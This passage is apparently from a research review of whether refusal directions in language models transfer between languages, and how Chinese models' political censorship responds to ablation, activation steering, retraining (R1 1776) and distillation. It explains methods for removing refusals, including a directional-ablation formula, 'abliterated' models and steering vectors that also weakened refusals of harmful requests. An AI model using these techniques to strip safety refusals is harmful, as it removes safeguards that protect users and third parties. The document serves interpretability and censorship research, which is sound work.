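In some languages, the refusal-related signal may also appear at a different layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English and Belarusian directions, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova takes this as evidence that Bashkir and Tajik both have a refusal-related signal that extraction at layer 30 misses. This is plausible, but similarity at another layer does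 not show that ablating a direction from that layer would remove refusals.

Smaller components of a model's activations may be less stable across languages than whole directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, which researchers hope correspond to separate concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was more active when the model refused in English but less active when it refused in Japanese. Dozens of other features associated with refusal in English had a weaker or reversed association in Japanese, Spanish or Dutch.

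This is weak evidence that the features change meaning. With 200 translated prompts and about 16,000 features, many features would correlate with English refusals by chance and fail to do so in any new sample, even an English one. An automated judge labeled each reply from only its first 30 tokens, and in a polite Japanese reply the refusal might come later. No one ablated the features to test whether they caused refusals. Wang and colleagues' Japanese directions transferred well to other languages, so a direction can work across languages even if some of its contributing features do not.

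### Training a model to refuse in one language

Training can also test whether refusal carries over from one language to another. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had already ablated. They trained the models to refuse again, using pairs of replies to the same harmful request and rewarding the refusal over the harmful answer. They then tested the models in 12 European languages with 1,400 harmful requests in each.

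Training in English alone greatly reduced harmful replies in other languages. The average share of requests that drew a harmful reply fell from 59% to 2.5% in the smaller model and from 68% to 5% in the larger one, though the larger model still gave harmful replies to 20% of requests in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak. Training it in all 12 languages reduced the average to 0.5%, but used 12 times as many examples. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. That is a reasonable standard for safety, but their results also show that most of the effect transferred.

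The source language strongly affected how well refusal carried over to other languages. When the researchers trained the smaller model in one language at a time, harmful replies in the other 11 languages averaged 2.7% after English training, 16% after Lithuanian and 22% after Latvian. Latvian training did teach the model to refuse in Latvian, where harmful replies fell from 54% to 8%, but in English they fell only from 75% to 35%. A model can therefore learn to refuse fairly reliably in one language without this carrying over well to others.

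After English training, the share of replies that the smaller model wrote in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from a general tendency to reply in English. The larger model still replied in the user's language almost every time.

These results concern training, which changes many parameters at once, so they do not show that a Latvian refusal direction would transfer poorly. They do suggest that frequent refusals may be necessary but not sufficient for a good source language. The amount of training text in that language may also matter. Limited text should be less of a problem for English and Chinese, which are both well represented in the training data of most Chinese models. Refusal directions for harmful requests also transfer well from each of these languages to the other.

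### A prediction about political censorship

If a good refusal direction has to be computed from questions in a language in which the model refuses, the best source language for a political direction should vary by model. GLM-Z1, for example, refused some of Frank's political questions in Chinese but none in English. A direction computed from its English questions should have little effect on its Chinese refusals, because there are no English refusals to identify the right direction from. Chinese questions should be a better source, although researchers would need many more than Frank's 16.

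Qwen2 should show the reverse, because it refused less in Chinese than in English in Leonard Lin's test. Qwen3-8B refused four questions in each language, so neither language has an obvious advantage. These predictions are based on harmful requests, and Ivanova's experiment doesn't test them directly.

The choice of source language should depend on refusals, not on censorship in general. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated far more official talking points in Chinese than in English, but that alone does not make Chinese the better source for a refusal direction. If most of the difference comes from steered answers, there may be few refusals in either language to compute a direction from.

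The prediction could fail because GLM-Z1's behavior in English differs from Qwen's in Bashkir. In Bashkir, Qwen rarely refuses and also separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly, and Ivanova's results cannot show which of these makes the direction weak. GLM-Z1 understands English well, and a simple classifier could identify politically sensitive English questions from the model's activations. If the same signal triggers its refusals in Chinese, ablating a direction computed from English questions could stop those refusals even though the model never refuses in English.

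A direction for some other kind of refusal might also work, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along any refusal-related direction has nearly the same effect. But for political questions, the main question is whether a useful direction has to represent the decision to refuse or only the detection of a sensitive subject. A model like GLM-Z1 is a good test because it appears to detect these subjects in both languages but refuses questions about them in only one.

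## Does a direction computed in one language remove political censorship in another?

No one appears to have published a direct test of this. Several groups have weakened political censorship by changing a model's activations, but almost all their results come from English questions. A 2024 study of Alibaba's Qwen2 compared refusals in English and Chinese before ablation, but reported only English results after it. Frank asked ablated models political questions in Chinese, but the only Chinese results he reports separately are for directions unrelated to politics.

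### From English fraud to Chinese politics

The best-studied refusal direction is computed from harmful requests in English, such as requests for help with fraud. Ablating it will lift political censorship in Chinese only if its effect carries over both from English to Chinese and from harmful requests to political questions. Directions computed from harmful requests do transfer between English and Chinese.

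A direction for harm looks harder to carry over to politics. Frank found that the harm and political directions were almost perpendicular in every model he compared except GLM-4, where the result depended on which political questions he used.

Researchers can avoid this problem by computing the direction from political questions. Transfer between languages then depends on how close the English political direction is to the Chinese one, which no one seems to have measured.

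Given Frank's cosines, ablating the harmful-request direction seems unlikely, on geometry alone, to remove political censorship in another language. Suppose the English and Chinese political directions had a cosine of 0.90, an angle of about 26°. If the English harmful-request direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the English political direction, an angle of about 87°, then its angle with the Chinese political direction must be between 87° − 26° = 61° and 87° + 26° = 113°. The cosine can be at most 0.48, so ablating the harmful-request direction would leave at least 88% of the difference between political and neutral questions in Chinese.

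However, perpendicular directions can still affect each other inside the network, so geometry alone doesn't show whether they are independent. Experiments in English suggest that such interactions occur with political refusals.

### Removing the harmful-request direction

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with 90 English questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward. In one test, they used copies of the models from which another developer had already removed the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts. They collected ten replies to each question, and another model judged which were refusals.

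Refusals fell from 6.4% to 0.8% in Qwen3-32B and from 17.6% to 0.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing a direction computed without any political questions can therefore prevent most political refusals, even in a model family where Frank found such directions to be almost perpendicular to political ones.

Some of the effect may have come from fine-tuning rather than ablation. After ablating the copies, the developer lightly fine-tuned them to repair any damage, and Casademunt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary chat data could by itself make the models more truthful about censored subjects. They did not test ablation without the repair.

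The models also had few refusals to remove because of how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 960 questions and kept the ones that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. A false answer scored 0 and a refusal 50, so this favoured questions the model answered falsely over those it refused. The researchers expected ablation to work much better on questions that the models always refuse.

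The answers themselves improved in Qwen3-32B, where the share of replies that contradicted a known fact fell from 37% to 23%. In Qwen3-VL-8B that share rose from 45% to 58%, but the replies also mentioned more of the correct facts (24.5%, up from 14.1%), so the model apparently made more claims overall, both true and false.

Frank ablated the harmful-request direction in Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning, and this worked less well. Of 48 replies to political questions, 35% were still refusals, another 23% were evasive, and none was fully accurate. Refusals had probably fallen, since Frank puts the original rate on his Tiananmen questions near 100%. But these figures do not support his claim that this ablation removes political censorship in Qwen3-8B.

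### Directions from English political questions

Frank also computed a political direction in each of four models, using 24 sensitive questions and 24 matched neutral ones. His formula for removing it has an extra factor, *a*:

x′ = x − a r(r·x)

When *a* is 1, this is directional ablation. In his main experiments on Qwen3-8B, Frank used values from 2 to 20. Taking the dot product of both sides with r shows what happens to the part of the activation along the political direction:

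r·x′ = (1 − a)(r·x)

That part points the opposite way with both *a* = 2 and *a* = 20, keeping its length in the first case and becoming 19 times as long in the second. This reverses the political signal more than it removes it, and the higher values could push the activations far outside their normal range.

The replies from Qwen3-8B were certainly strange. The model stopped refusing, but it described the wrong events, with Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign. Human reviewers sorted the replies into these categories:

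| Reply from Qwen3-8B | Political direction (96 replies) | Harmful-request direction (48 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text unrelated to the question | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasive | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B's political direction also carries factual knowledge, so removing the signal that a question is about Tiananmen also removes what the model knows about Tiananmen. The harmful-request direction produced no wrong events, which fits his explanation. However, the factor *a* multiplies the component along the direction, and political questions presumably have a larger component along the political direction than along the harmful-request one, so the same factor would have disturbed them more. Frank also combined replies from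 different strengths, including some at which he says the model became less coherent, so his figures cannot show how much of the confusion a plain ablation would cause.

The other three models were GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4. Frank reports that they answered accurately once he had ablated the political direction, and none of them described a wrong event. But they were already fairly accurate before he changed anything. These are the numbers of replies in each category, pooled across models:

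| Reply | Before ablation | Political direction ablated | Harmful-request direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong or invented facts | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total replies | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Accurate replies rose by two out of 32, which could easily be chance. The results show that ablation did little harm in these models, but they are weak evidence that it removed censorship, because there was not much censorship in English to remove.

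A direction's effect also depends on the questions used to compute it. A direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from about 100% to zero. One computed from eight subjects reduced refusals on a broad set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Frank suggests that the broader direction dilutes what is specific to each subject. If so, a direction can transfer poorly between subjects in the same language, and a test of transfer between languages would need to use the same subjects in both.

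Frank repeated the Tiananmen experiment in an appendix because he had originally chosen the ablation strength using some of the same questions he tested it on. In the repeat, he used separate questions for choosing the strength and for testing it, and the model refused almost none of the test questions after ablation. It had refused none of them before ablation, so the repeat cannot confirm that ablation stops refusals.

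*Refusal Steering*, a paper from the company Multiverse Computing, reports a much larger effect in Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers computed vectors from political questions that the model refused and a wide range of other prompts that it answered. They pushed the activations away from refusal instead of ablating the direction. On 340 political questions, refusals fell from 92% to 24%. The model refused 99% of harmful requests before and after.

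The study's judge model was told to count state-aligned narratives and distorted facts as refusals, so the fall in refusals from 92% to 24% covers more kinds of political censorship than outright refusal. However, the same judge helped choose the prompts used to compute the vectors, so any consistent mistake it made could have affected both the vectors and the scores. The researchers did not check whether the new answers were accurate. They regard 24% as full removal because some of the prompts could count as incitement and they thought a refusal rate of 30–40% reasonable.

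Removing political refusals sometimes reduced refusals of harmful requests too. When the researchers used only prompts about China and a simple difference-in-means, the 80-billion-parameter model's political refusals fell to 33% and its refusals of harmful requests fell to 81%. In two models with four billion parameters, even the more elaborate method reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% or 99% to 78% in one and 55% in the other. The researchers think smaller models represent different kinds of refusal in much the same way. Frank found nearly perpendicular directions in other small models, which suggests otherwise, but he measured the angle between directions, whereas the researchers measured behaviour. Both results could be right if the two signals start out separate and later feed into the same refusal.

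### Making a model think before it answers

DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate R1, its reasoning model. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, noticed that they often skip this step when the question is political. A seven-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5 skipped it for 75% of 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 5% of harmful ones and 2% of harmless ones.

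The model refused 32% of the sensitive prompts, almost always without reasoning first. It answered another 44% without reasoning, and these answers often followed the government's position. Skipping the reasoning was therefore a sign of both forms of political censorship, and a program can detect it from a single token.

Cyberey and Evans found a direction by averaging the model's activations across prompts, weighting each prompt by how likely the model was to end its reasoning at once instead of beginning it. Pushing the activations the opposite way made the model reason about subjects it had avoided. For example, it listed reasons why the Tiananmen killings are taboo in China, such as political suppression.

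The model's answer about Taiwan shifted gradually. At first it endorsed Beijing's one-China principle. With a moderate push it acknowledged that the issue was complex, and with a stronger one it called Taiwan an independent nation. If the direction only controlled whether the model censored its answers, a stronger push should not have kept changing its position. The direction may also affect which side the model takes, in which case the last answer is no more the model's "real" view than the first.

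These are single examples, and the main results include neither censorship rates before and after nor a test in Chinese. The sensitive prompts came from two collections that *Refusal Steering* also used. One consists of questions that Qwen2 refused in English, so it may miss questions that a model refuses only in Chinese.

The table compares the English results that include refusal rates before and after. The normalised effect here is simply the share of refusals that the intervention removed:

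| Source | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.88 |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6% | 0.6% | 0.97 |
| *Refusal Steering* | Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.4% | 23.8% | 0.74 |
| *Refusal Steering* | 4B reasoning model | 81.5% | 34.7% | 0.57 |
| *Refusal Steering* | 4B standard model | 89.1% | 32.7% | 0.63 |
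| Frank, eight subjects | Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 18.4% | 0.22 |

The studies used different questions, methods and definitions of refusal, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. The table does show that researchers can remove most political refusals in English in several Qwen models, sometimes with a direction unrelated to politics.

### Qwen2 in English and Chinese

The developer Leonard Lin came closest to a comparison between languages in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024). He asked two chatbots to suggest sensitive questions, kept about 95 that Qwen2-7B reliably refused in English, and had one of the chatbots translate them into Simplified Chinese. The model refused over 80% fewer of them in Chinese, or no more than about 19.

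Part of this gap comes from how Lin chose the questions. Suppose a model refused half of all sensitive questions in each language, but not the same half. If someone kept only the questions it refused in English, it would refuse fewer of them in Chinese. Qwen2's refusals did depend on small differences between prompts, as Willison (2024) also noted. When asked about Taiwan's political status, it replied that Taiwan had never been a country, but when Lin wrote "Tell me about Taiwan", it gave an ordinary description of a self-governed island. The selection probably does not explain the whole gap, but the gap's true size cannot be determined from these questions.

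The model refused less often in Chinese, but some of its answers were false. When Lin asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs, the model always refused in English, while in Chinese it called the camps a lie spread by people who wanted to hold back China's development. Lin also asked about the "chained woman", a trafficked woman found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The model refused to say who she was in English, and in Chinese it invented a story about a woman in the 1930s who resisted an arranged marriage.

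After Lin ablated a refusal direction, English refusals fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, a normalised effect of about 0.8. The model's score on a mixture of standard tests stayed at 0.43. But its English answers now resembled its Chinese ones. When asked in English about the camps, the ablated model called them "a complete lie made up by those with ulterior motives", almost exactly what the original model had written in Chinese.

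This suggests that the English refusals had been blocking an answer that the model already gave in Chinese. It is evidence that the model draws on the same material in both languages when it doesn't refuse. It does not show that the direction transferred, because Lin gives no refusal rate in Chinese after ablation. He also does not say which prompts he used to compute the direction, so its source language is uncertain.

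A test in Chinese could have shown only a small effect. If ablation had removed the same share of refusals as in English, it would have changed at most about 15 answers. Knowing which questions the model kept refusing would still have been useful. The model refused about a fifth of the questions in English after ablation and less than a fifth in Chinese before ablation. If these were mostly the same questions, the model may have had a second, stronger kind of refusal that worked in both languages and that one direction did not capture.

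### Frank's Chinese questions

Frank came close to a direct test. He had political directions computed from English questions, and he asked 16 political questions in Chinese. Reviewers read the Chinese replies of four models, both unmodified and after ablation of control directions, which represented sentiment, formality or nothing in particular. They found propaganda in 29 of 64 replies both before and after ablation.

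This control shows that disturbing the activations does not by itself reduce steered answers in Chinese. The obvious next step was to ablate the political direction and ask the same 16 questions again, but Frank reports no such result in the main text or the two appendices.

The missing test may nevertheless be hidden in a total. Frank also counted how many questions each model refused before ablation, and how much the control directions changed that number:

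| Model | Refused before ablation | Largest change from a control direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4 | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

The 48 questions listed for four of the models may be Frank's 32 English questions plus his 16 Chinese ones. These are the same four models whose Chinese replies the reviewers read. Elsewhere in his results, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 refused none of the English questions and about three and two of the Chinese ones, respectively, which matches the table. The numbers for the other two models do not fit as well.

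Frank writes that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. If that claim covers these questions, including the Chinese ones, then a direction computed in English stopped Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 from refusing in Chinese. But he describes the main ablation experiment as covering 32 questions, which would exclude the Chinese ones, and he does not report results separately by language. Even if the claim does cover them, the effect would be two or three replies per model, no more than the change from a control direction.

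Frank's data also show that a failure to transfer would be hard to interpret in some models. He recomputed each political direction many times from random samples of the same questions. In Qwen3-8B, the new directions had cosines above 0.95 with the original from the 12th layer on, but in GLM-4 the cosines were only 0.55 to 0.80. By the rule for how much of a difference remains after ablation, removing one of GLM-4's English directions would leave 60% to 84% of another English direction. If an English direction failed to work on GLM-4's Chinese refusals, the cause might therefore be a noisy estimate rather than the change of language.

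Frank thinks the direction is unstable in GLM-4 and Phi-4 because these models have little political training for it to reflect. That fits the evidence from harmful requests that a direction works poorly when computed in a language in which the model seldom refuses. Both models refused only in Chinese, so Chinese questions might give a more stable direction, but Frank did not compute one.

The evidence is clearer that a direction does not carry over from one model to another. Frank ablated Qwen3-8B's political direction in GLM-4, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. The direction's cosine similarity with GLM-4's own political direction was 0.004, and refusals went from five of 48 to four. A test between languages therefore has to compute and ablate the direction in the same model.

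### A decision in Chinese words

Whether a direction transfers could also depend on which layers determine whether the model censors. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* describes three directions in the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B. One represents whether the subject is sensitive for the Chinese government, another whether to refuse, and the third whether to deflect or give propaganda. Increasing or decreasing any of them changes the model's behaviour. Later layers turn the combined signal into text.

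Around layer 24 of this model, the decision appears as Chinese tokens even when the prompt is in English, and later layers translate it. If English and Chinese questions both pass through this stage, a direction computed from English questions might well affect the answers to Chinese ones. This is the best reason so far to expect political censorship to transfer between languages in a recent Qwen model.

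It is still indirect evidence. The Chinese tokens also appear when someone asks for help with bank phishing, so they are not specific to politics. They may appear only because the model tends to use Chinese internally, as LLaDA-8B did in Shnaidman and colleagues' experiment. Even if the two languages share a final stage, different subjects could trigger it in each.

Qwen3.5 may also be unsuitable for testing refusals, because the versions that Frank tested steer their answers instead of refusing. The direction to test would be the one for deflection and propaganda. Someone could compute it from English questions and check whether ablating it makes the Chinese answers more accurate.

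### The tests that are missing

The table shows the combinations researchers have reported. Each row is a source for the direction, and each column is a language in which researchers tested the direction's effect on political censorship.

| Source of the direction | Political questions in English | Political questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Political questions in English | *Refusal Steering*: large fall in refusals. Frank: refusals fell, but the size depended on the subjects | No separate result |
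| Political questions in Chinese | None | None |
| Harmful requests, probably in English | Casademunt and colleagues: refusals almost disappeared. Frank: 35% refusals remained in Qwen3-8B | None |
| Harmful requests in Chinese | None | None |
| Other or unspecified prompts | Lin: refusals fell to about 20%. Cyberey and Evans: examples only | None |
| Control directions | Frank: small changes | Frank: no change in propaganda |

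No one has reported computing a political direction from English questions, ablating it, and measuring censorship in Chinese, or doing the reverse. There is also no reported test of whether a direction computed from Chinese political questions removes censorship in Chinese. Without that result, a researcher who found that an English direction failed in Chinese could not tell whether the change in language caused the failure or whether no single direction would have worked.

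## What stays censored in the other language once refusals are removed?

Once refusals are removed, the remaining censorship is mostly in the content of the answers. Several Chinese-developed models already answer nearly every political question asked in Chinese, usually with the government's framing, so removing refusals alone changes little. Further training can in principle change the answers themselves, but in the best-known attempt, Perplexity's R1 1776, it worked much better in English than in Chinese.

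### How much removing refusals can change

Removing refusals can reduce political censorship by no more than the share of questions the model refused. In Yang and colleagues' study of pictures and text, the seven Chinese models refused 4.1% of the time and steered 18.7% of their replies in Chinese, compared with 5.2% and 7.1% in English. If ablation turned every refusal into an accurate answer, total censorship would fall only from 22.8% to 18.7% in Chinese, and from 12.3% to 7.1% in English.

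Total censorship would then be 2.6 times as common in Chinese as in English, up from 1.9 times before ablation. An ablation that removed every refusal in both languages could therefore widen the relative gap between them.

Even this is optimistic, because a model that stops refusing may give a steered answer instead, as Qwen2 did in English after Lin's ablation. Developers have also published versions of DeepSeek's R1 with refusal ablated, which they call "abliterated". *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that these versions still guided users toward official positions. In the project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025), one "uncensored" version answered a question about Taiwan by saying the island had been part of China "since ancient times". Neither publication compares these versions across languages.

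### Chinese replies read by people

Refusals were also a small part of the censorship in Frank's tests, which used written questions. His eight Chinese-developed models refused 13 or 14 of 128 questions in Chinese, so removing every refusal would have changed at most 11% of the replies.

Two people independently read 32 Chinese replies from each of four models. The 32 came from the same 16 questions, answered once by the unmodified model and once after ablation of an unrelated direction, which made no difference to the amount of propaganda. The reviewers used "propaganda" for replies in the government's framing:

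| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because a reply could be both propaganda and factually wrong.

Removing refusals would not reduce Qwen2.5-7B's censorship on these questions, because the reviewers found no refusals. GLM-4, by contrast, was accurate when it answered, so refusals made up nearly all of its censorship in Chinese. Ablation could remove almost all of that censorship if GLM-4 then answered the refused questions as accurately as the others. Its answers to those questions might be less accurate, though, because the questions a model refuses may be the ones its developer trained it hardest on.

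DeepSeek-R1 7B is harder to classify. The reviewers marked 41% of its replies as evasive and none as refusals, although Frank's automated count found two refusals in 16 questions. Ablation might affect any evasive replies that changed the subject. The reviewers also agreed least about evasion, scoring 0.40, compared with 0.79 for propaganda and 1.0 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

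### Qwen's move from refusing to steering

Frank also had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the Chinese answers for steering. A score of 1 meant a neutral answer, 3 a noticeable government perspective with some facts, and 5 pure talking points that denied established facts. The averages leave out refusals. For four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the results were:

| Model | Released | Refused in Chinese (of 16) | Average steering score |
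|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Alibaba's models seem to have steered their Chinese answers throughout. Steering was already heavy in the oldest model and reached the top of the scale in the Qwen3.5 models. Refusals rose from 6% to 25% by Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in the Qwen3.5 models. Frank concludes that steering has replaced refusal as the main form of control in this family, which fits the change from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5 but not the earlier rise in refusals.

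The trend rests on four models of different sizes and 16 questions, and a change of four refusals is small. The scores are also uncertain. When Frank compared AI judges with a human reviewer on 96 replies from his ablation experiments, Gemini marked 43 as evasive in the government's favour, and the human agreed on only 14 of those. Gemini often mistook incomplete answers for politically evasive ones, so it may have inflated the steering scores. No one checked the perfect scores for Qwen3.5 against human labels.

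Gemini's ranking of the models is more trustworthy than its exact scores. For the four models that people also reviewed, it gave average scores of 4.33 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.54 for DeepSeek-R1 7B, 1.83 for Phi-4 and 1.08 for GLM-4. Ranking the models by the share of propaganda the reviewers found gives the same order. Gemini also scored answers to the matched questions about Western events at about 1 for every model, so it did not rate answers as steered on every topic.

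Other Chinese models scored between these extremes. OpenBMB's MiniCPM4.1 refused nothing and averaged 4.38, while GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75. GLM-Z1's score suggests that many of its Chinese answers would remain steered even if ablation stopped all its refusals.

Frank's published steering scores cover only the Chinese questions and the Western comparisons. They show how much steering would remain in Chinese after ablation, but not how much less would remain in English.

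### R1 1776

Developers can also try to remove censorship by retraining a model on accurate answers. Unlike ablating refusal, this can directly change what the model writes when it does answer. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained this way.

Perplexity's experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and the company used the list to build a classifier that recognised them in several languages. It then searched its users' questions, with their permission, for ones that the classifier flagged with high confidence, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. This produced 40,000 multilingual prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, and Perplexity collected factual answers to train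 on.

Perplexity's own evaluation was also multilingual. The company's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test set of more than 1,000 examples, on which human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised reply. Perplexity calls the resulting model "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

Outside testers soon found that this was much less true in Chinese. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that R1 1776 had refused a high number of Chinese requests in a 50-request test by xlr8harder, but gave no exact rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations, so awkward wording may have contributed to some refusals.

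The China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found that R1 1776 treated most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original R1 in English, but gave largely the same steered answers in Chinese. Those answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China, praised the government's record in Xinjiang and dismissed reports of human rights abuses there as false accusations by foreign forces.

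The kind of request may again explain the difference, since xlr8harder asked for critical essays and the China Media Project asked questions. R1 1776 therefore seems to have kept both forms of censorship in Chinese.

The reason multilingual training worked so unevenly is less clear. The 40,000 prompts came from Perplexity's users, and perhaps few of them wrote in Chinese. Xlr8harder called the result a "generalization failure", meaning that what the model learned from the new examples did not fully carry over to Chinese. Xlr8harder thought censored Chinese training text had made this worse. The effects of retraining can carry over unevenly between languages, as they did from Latvian to English in Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment.

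Both outside tests are small, and neither reports rates for R1 and R1 1776 on the same Chinese questions. They show that censorship remained in Chinese, but not how much of it Perplexity removed.

### Training an American model on DeepSeek's output

A July 2026 study by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, seems more encouraging. The company tested whether a model picks up censorship from a Chinese one through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the student was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

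*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a developer forum post by CTGT's founder (username cgorlla), describes the test. The company wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a sensitive subject in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched 96 human scores (a correlation of 0.948). On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for replies about China differed by 45 points from its scores for replies about other places. For each student model, the difference stayed within one point of its value before training.

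*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student wrote that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

The headline of Albergotti's article overstates the result. The student model, GPT-OSS, had no comparable censorship before training, so CTGT showed that it did not acquire any, not that censorship can be removed from a Chinese model. CTGT also trained the student only on finance problems, with nothing about sensitive subjects in China. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers about Xinjiang would probably learn to repeat them.

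CTGT chose unrelated material to test for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's habits from visibly unrelated data. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a Llama 2 model and a Qwen2.5 model to produce unwanted behaviour, then trained student models only on their harmless output. The behaviour still carried over when they tested the students with 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard safety test set.

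Earlier research found subliminal learning mainly when teacher and student started from the same model. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS started from different models, so CTGT's founder expected the result. The founder thinks censorship is more likely to pass from a Chinese teacher to a Chinese student, which CTGT plans to test with Qwen.

Two existing models were made by training a Chinese base model on the output of a Chinese teacher model. DeepSeek-R1 7B, which is based on Qwen2.5, gave mostly propaganda when Frank tested it in Chinese. Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs trained on R1's output, gave the official position on Taiwan in both Chinese and English when the China Media Project tested it. Neither result shows whether the censorship came from the teacher or the base model.

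CTGT conducted the study itself, with a single teacher and one family of students. Neither the founder's account nor Albergotti's article says which languages CTGT used or mentions a comparison between them, so the student might behave differently in Chinese, as R1 1776 did.

### Modified models in other languages

A modified model can also remain censored in languages other than Chinese. Colville and colleagues tested models that companies in several countries had built on Chinese ones.

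The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek V3. NurAI tended to revert to DeepSeek's official positions when asked questions in Chinese. On some sensitive subjects it also gave the official line in English, but its answers in Malay and Indonesian were more balanced and cited Western news sources. But when asked in Malay and Indonesian about China's international reputation, it gave only praise, and in Malay it refused to recommend any Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Its answer about who owned one area claimed by China, Malaysia and Indonesia depended on the language of the question.

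The Japanese company Abeja built its model on Qwen2.5. When the testers asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations briefly and added the Chinese government's denials. One of its replies was in Chinese. When a Japanese question used only the Japanese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model acknowledged Japanese control of them. When the testers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it claimed that the islands had always belonged to China.

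A Singaporean model built on Qwen3 also repeated propaganda in some languages but not others. Such differences could come from the new developer's training or from the original model. Colville and colleagues found that an unmodified Qwen3 model aggressively defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. Qwen2.5 showed a different pattern, listing criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. Testers would need to ask the original model the same questions to show what a developer's changes achieved in each language.

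Retraining can introduce a new difference between languages. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. When the testers asked it about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, it described the facts in English but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Colville and colleagues suggest that some developers may deliberately train models to suit local laws and audiences.

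These tests are good at finding examples but cannot show how common they are. The group reports no rates, and it asked a question three times only if it doubted the first answer. Small changes in wording could also reverse the result. NurAI gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", but returned propaganda when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's".

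### Training data or a learned policy

Steered answers can come from something other than a refusal policy. R1 1776's answers about Taiwan may reflect the censored Chinese text it learned from, an explanation that the computational linguist Vagrant Gautam finds plausible in TechCrunch's report. The China Media Project also attributes the slant that remains in "uncensored" models to training, including both the text they learned from and the tests developers use to check their political answers.

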